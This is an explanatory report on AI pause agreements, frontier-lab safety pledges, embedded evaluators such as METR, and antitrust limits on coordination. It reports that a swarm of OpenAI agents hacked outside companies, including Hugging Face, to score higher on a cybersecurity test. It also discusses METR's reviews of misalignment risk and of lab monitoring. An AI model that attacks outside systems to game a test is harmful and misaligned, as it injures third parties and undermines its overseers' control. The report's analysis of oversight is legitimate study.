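The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how hard it is to get every country to join and stay. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left and built them despite sanctions. The world has survived these exceptions, but the draft treaty is based on the assumption that it could not survive even one superintelligence built outside the agreement. The draft therefore allows force against outsiders, which carries all the dangers of using sabotage as a penalty.

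The draft handles disputes between its two leaders less convincingly. An inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The two would then have to rely on their own intelligence agencies, as they would without a treaty.

### When a moratorium would serve a state's own interest

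A state that is frightened enough of losing control of AI does not need threats or rewards to join. How frightened two rival states must be before a moratorium on superintelligence suits them both depends on the circumstances. The first row below is the evenly matched race from the model by Roussel and colleagues, and the other rows apply their formulas to different situations. Each figure is the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely:

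| Situation | A joint pause is possible above | A joint pause is the only outcome above |
|---|---|---|
| Even match, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but racing improves the odds less | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Even match, loser still gets 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader has an 80% chance, winner takes all | 3.1 | 3.1 |

In the first row, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. In the second row, technical uncertainty is greater and racing raises that chance only to 68 percent, so the state gains less by racing. Sharing the benefits of AI with the loser also makes a pause easier.

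The last row shows that a clear lead has two effects. The state that is behind can raise its chance of winning from 20 to 53 percent by racing alone, so it has to fear a loss of control more before it will pause. But once it fears that enough to pause, the leader is already willing to pause whatever its rival does, so neither has to worry about trust. In an even match, trust matters whenever the harm from losing control is between 1.6 and 8.9.

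Roussel and colleagues argue that states may be getting closer to these thresholds. They cite opinion polls, warnings from leading researchers, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show how bad governments think losing control would be. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The model has only two states and a single round. The paper defends using two states on the grounds that few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. It predicts that adding more states would narrow the conditions under which a moratorium is rational.

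### The case for fewer parties

Some economists would keep the group small from the start. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that climate negotiators would do better to include only the 20 or so largest emitters than to work through the United Nations, where every state takes part. In a small group, there are fewer suspects when something goes wrong, and each member's departure matters more to the rest. In Barrett's models, two parties can always sustain full cooperation if they are patient enough.

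For AI, a small group could begin with the United States and China. An agreement between them would be enough for as long as everyone else was far behind or dependent on the group's chips. Downloadable models narrow that gap, because a third country can start from one instead of training its own from scratch. That country would still need many chips to go much further, so a two-country agreement depends heavily on control of the chip supply.

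A more radical proposal is to replace the rival programmes with one joint project, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested in 2023. Inspectors would have one declared programme to watch, though they would still have to search for secret projects elsewhere. The consortium's members would share the results, so none of them would lose by coming second.

Aarne and Petrie compare agreements by how much the first defector improves its chance of winning. By that test, a joint project could be very stable if all its members had the same knowledge, since a member that left would take nothing the others lacked. But the country that hosted the computers could seize them along with the models. Dividing the computers among the members would prevent this, but each could then start its own programme. Members with equal knowledge would also be in the situation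 where Gan found a pause hardest to sustain.

A joint project could also build something dangerous, even without pressure from rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rejects such a project as a first step, on the grounds that no international body knows how to align superintelligent AI either. It proposes halting development first, and lists a cautious, globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions later.

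## What developers have pledged and who checks it

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have made promises about safety, and in 2026 some of them also began to make promises about speed. Most of these promises depend on the company's word. Outsiders now check some of them but cannot punish a company that breaks one.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House, among other things, to let outsiders test their models for dangers and to protect the models' weights. Nine more had joined by mid-2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and 11 companies got zero for protecting weights. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define an intolerable level of risk and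 not to develop or deploy a model that they could not keep below it. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of the resulting policies and gave them between 8 and 35 percent. Both studies relied on what the companies published, so a low score could mean that a company had done little or that it had disclosed little.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

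Some safety policies let a company relax its safeguards if a rival fails to match them. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. It would still have to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

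A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful means the company doesn't have to hold back while the rival races ahead. But the same company decides whether a rival has triggered the clause, and it gains from relaxing its safeguards. With several competitors, the least careful one can trigger the clause for all the others. If that rival has no safeguards, a company can stay stricter than it by doing very little.

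According to Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandons the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his list of complaints. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

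Companies also write clauses about slowing down if their rivals do. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as saying it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if rivals close to the frontier verifiably did the same. An expectation is weaker than a promise, and the quoted sentence doesn't specify who would verify the slowdown or whether Chinese developers count as close to the frontier. If every company adopted the same sentence, each could wait indefinitely for the others to go first. A shared agreement with a start date would solve this, but antitrust law makes signing one risky.

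### From the employees' statement to Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They made no promise about how fast their own companies would develop AI, so outsiders had nothing to check.

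The subject became more urgent after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. He later said developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's could cause a catastrophe. He proposed three steps:

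1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee. They verify that it follows its safety practices and commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

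Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, which Amodei considers the key to verifying any promise about pace. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei also ranked the agreements governments might reach with China. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He expected testing models before release to be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself to be harder still. Inspectors can test a finished model without learning how the developer made it, but they would have to follow the research to enforce a speed limit.

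The heads of the rival companies responded within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Of the three, only Altman is reported to have added a specific action, saying OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

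These endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies will do, since even a company that intends to race gains if its rivals slow down. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to protect itself.

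Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed down on their own by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. Finke estimates that lead at around seven months.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training frontier models should set up:

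- **Internal controls:** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) during training and deployment. It also makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- **Internal checks:** A separate team confirms that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **Outside assessment:** An independent auditor or evaluator judges whether the controls work.
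- **Board oversight:** An independent committee of directors receives reports from everyone involved and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They did not agree to any limit on speed, so a company could set up all four layers and still train as fast as it liked.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, so the main penalty for a breach would be embarrassment. In Gan's example, if a cheater faced a 50 percent chance of exposure and its rivals did not resume racing, the embarrassment would have to lower its payoff by 1.4 to deter it, almost as much as the 1.5 that each developer gains from joint restraint.

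Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI's staff had seen the danger but could not make the company act. A board committee could help, as long as its members are willing to overrule the executives.

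The White House also took steps in September, during a Chinese state visit, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline carries only what each government chooses to report, and it places no limits on either country. It could still prevent a mistake by letting a government ask about a worrying sign before reacting. But a report about a dangerous capability could convince the other side that it is falling behind, as in Ding's model of safety warnings.

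### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

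Anthropic will also test a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to make later models more capable.

Both measures change what a developer does, which most of the earlier pledges did not. They are also unconditional, so a rival benefits whether or not it responds. Nothing stops Anthropic from ending either one early, and its rivals cannot see for themselves when pretraining begins.

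In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let the government block dangerous releases or internal training. The power to block would add an enforceable consequence, which all the voluntary pledges lack. Lifland supports it but expects disputes over judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is still so immature.

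### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators who are experts in testing models, hold no shares in the company, and do not depend on it financially.

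OpenAI followed in mid-November with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The arrangements differ:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Kind of access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and workspace | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Each assessor publishes independently |
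| Power the company keeps | It can require some redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises the lack of a veto, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasises the redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture on more restricted terms.

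An evaluator with an employee's access can talk to staff, read internal messages and notice a project that nobody mentioned, none of which is possible by re-running training segments. But the evaluator sees only what an ordinary employee could see, so a company could still hide a project from it the way it would hide one from most staff.

METR now works inside both companies. If the companies agreed on a common pace, METR could in principle tell each that the other was complying without revealing any secrets, but neither company has given it that role.

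### What METR found and what it could publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much such a check can establish. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Working under older terms, the reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

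Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

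For an agreement between rivals, the reasons a model was judged safe matter more than the judgment itself. A model that is safe because it is weak stops being safe once it improves, so the October finding is weak evidence about Anthropic's next model. A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would need evidence about its methods, and the reviewers found that evidence inadequate.

Two further reviews followed on 5 November, with much greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

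The other review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what the company told the public with what it told METR. The public report described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

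The gap between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. A rival that read only the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold, while METR could see that it was about at the threshold. If a future agreement attached consequences to crossing such a threshold, every company would have a reason to report a number just below it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. This was a legitimate aim, since publishing the evidence could have sped up the race the evaluators were there to help slow. But the redactions leave outsiders little means of testing METR's conclusions.

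METR can at least reveal that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It had less freedom in the earlier pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, where it removed some supporting details without marking every removal and offered companies a "silent exit". METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the pilot's design.

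The reviews were also slow to reach the public. METR published its findings about the models of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival that learned of a violation that late could already have lost its lead. Embedded staff should be able to report a violation much sooner, but nobody has promised to tell rivals by a set deadline.

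### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR as a whole would probably have to withdraw if its staff faced the independence rules for financial auditors.

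METR appears more financially independent than this suggests. It is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses conflicts that it cannot remove. Companies do give it the access and free use of their models that it needs for its work. But its published reviews have called a developer's evidence inadequate, which an evaluator controlled by that developer would be unlikely to do.

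But Anthropic's competitors also have to trust the evaluator. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that industry sceptics consider METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic unacceptable to competitors. A Chinese developer would have even less reason to trust an evaluator based in California. The parties to a shared log have the same problem when each trusts only its own witnesses. As in that case, it would help if each side chose evaluators and they worked together inside every company.

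Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can remove its evaluators, while a bank cannot remove its supervisors. If Anthropic removed METR's evaluators, METR could only tell the public. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would fix this.

### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to train fewer or smaller models could look like such an agreement, and a good motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

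A company can face antitrust action even for hinting publicly at a deal with its rivals. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using a call with investors to propose a truce in a price war. Regulators could see a similar proposal in an AI developer's public offer to slow down if others do, although a safety policy has a much better justification than a price truce.

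Lawfare argues that both real and imagined legal risks discourage companies from cooperating on safety, and that a coordinated pause presents the problem in its sharpest form. Amodei also calls some kinds of coordination "legally challenging". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, which is true of anything it does alone. The companies have several ways round the obstacle:

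- **Acting alone:** A company can slow down on its own initiative, as Anthropic did, but this doesn't bind anyone else.
- **Agreeing on safety standards:** Joint rules on testing or security are easier to defend than a limit on training. The meetings planned under the White House accord fit here, though the president's approval gives the companies no immunity.
- **Asking for clearance:** The Justice Department can state in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan. Private parties could still sue.
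- **Using a government-sponsored agreement:** Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow one have a defence against antitrust claims.
- **Lobbying for a law:** Competitors may jointly ask for legislation, even if it would restrict competition. A legal limit would bind every company in the country, including those that opposed it.

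A law is the strongest of these because it also adds a penalty. The employees' July statement pointed toward one by addressing the government. A government-sponsored agreement would probably be quicker, but a reckless company could refuse to join. Neither would bind Chinese developers. Binding them would require an agreement between the two governments.

Companies should also be careful about using a common evaluator to coordinate. If METR told each of two companies how fast the other was developing AI so that both could slow down, a court could treat the arrangement as an agreement between the companies, even if they never spoke to each other.

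### Do the pledges protect the companies that made them?

Some critics think that rules on the pace of AI development would mainly help the companies already in front. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley warn that a slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage. Gavin Baker, also an investor, accepts that Amodei is sincere but adds that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* likewise predicts that regulation will entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors.

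A pause that works does preserve the gap between leader and follower, and Amodei's essay presents it as a benefit that companies could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when he published it. But a rule can benefit the leaders and still reduce a real danger. How much a rule protects the leaders depends on its design. Embedded evaluators burden the largest companies but not a small competitor. Restrictions on downloadable models would help Anthropic and OpenAI far more, because many American companies use such models to avoid depending on those two. Olson notes that most of the best downloadable models are Chinese, so a serious attempt to control them could lead to a ban on their use.

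Critics on the other side think the pledges are too weak. Calvin's list also includes about $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business from before his call for pacing, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. Unlike the draft, his November essay argues that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed.

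Amodei's broader defence is what he calls a race to the top, in which a successful company adopts a safety practice, recruits and customers come to expect it, and competitors have to copy it. OpenAI, for example, decided to admit evaluators days after Anthropic did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying in the lead Anthropic also pushes its rivals to develop superintelligence faster, and that even its best practices are far from sufficient. Both effects can occur at once. Competitors can easily copy a practice such as admitting evaluators, but a company that copied a long delay could fall behind.

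Lifland tries to estimate the effect of Anthropic's new measures. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues while the pretraining run waits. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies that are only months apart. The delay may be substantial commercially, since customers will wait longer for Anthropic's next model.

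Waiting periods do much better in the same model because they keep the newest AI out of the research that builds the next one:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day figures assume that the waiting period stays in force the whole time AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. The 60- to 90-day figures assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. All the estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that Anthropic's two-week experiment could matter more than the more widely reported six-week delay, if the company continues it and others adopt it. The experiment would also be harder for outsiders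 to check, because they would have to know what each internal model was doing on a given day.

### Scoring the pledges

The scores below are judgments about how far a rival could rely on each pledge. "Partial" means the pledge offers some help but not enough to rely on.

| Pledge | Record | Check | Consequence | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Partial: companies' own disclosures | Partial: researchers scored what was public | None | None |
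| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Partial: published safety policies | Partial: researchers graded the policies | None | None |
| Clauses that relax safeguards if a rival has weaker ones | Partial: OpenAI promised to announce changes | None: the company judges its own case | Partial: the rival loses its advantage | None |
| Offer to slow down if others do | None | None: no verifier named | Partial: the company could resume racing | None |
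| Employees' statement, July 2026 | None | None | None | None |
| Leaders' endorsements of pacing, September 2026 | None | None | None | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Partial: reports to the company's board | Partial: an outside auditor | None | None |
| US–China incident hotline | Partial: whatever each side reports | None | None | Partial: quick contact after an incident |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Partial: internal records | Partial: wide access, many redactions | None beyond publicity | Partial: constant access, slow reports |
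| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Partial: internal records | Partial: agreed scope, possible redactions | None beyond publicity | Partial: OpenAI can request delays |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Partial: a public announcement | Partial: evaluators could confirm it | None | None |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Partial: internal records | Partial: evaluators could confirm it | None | None |
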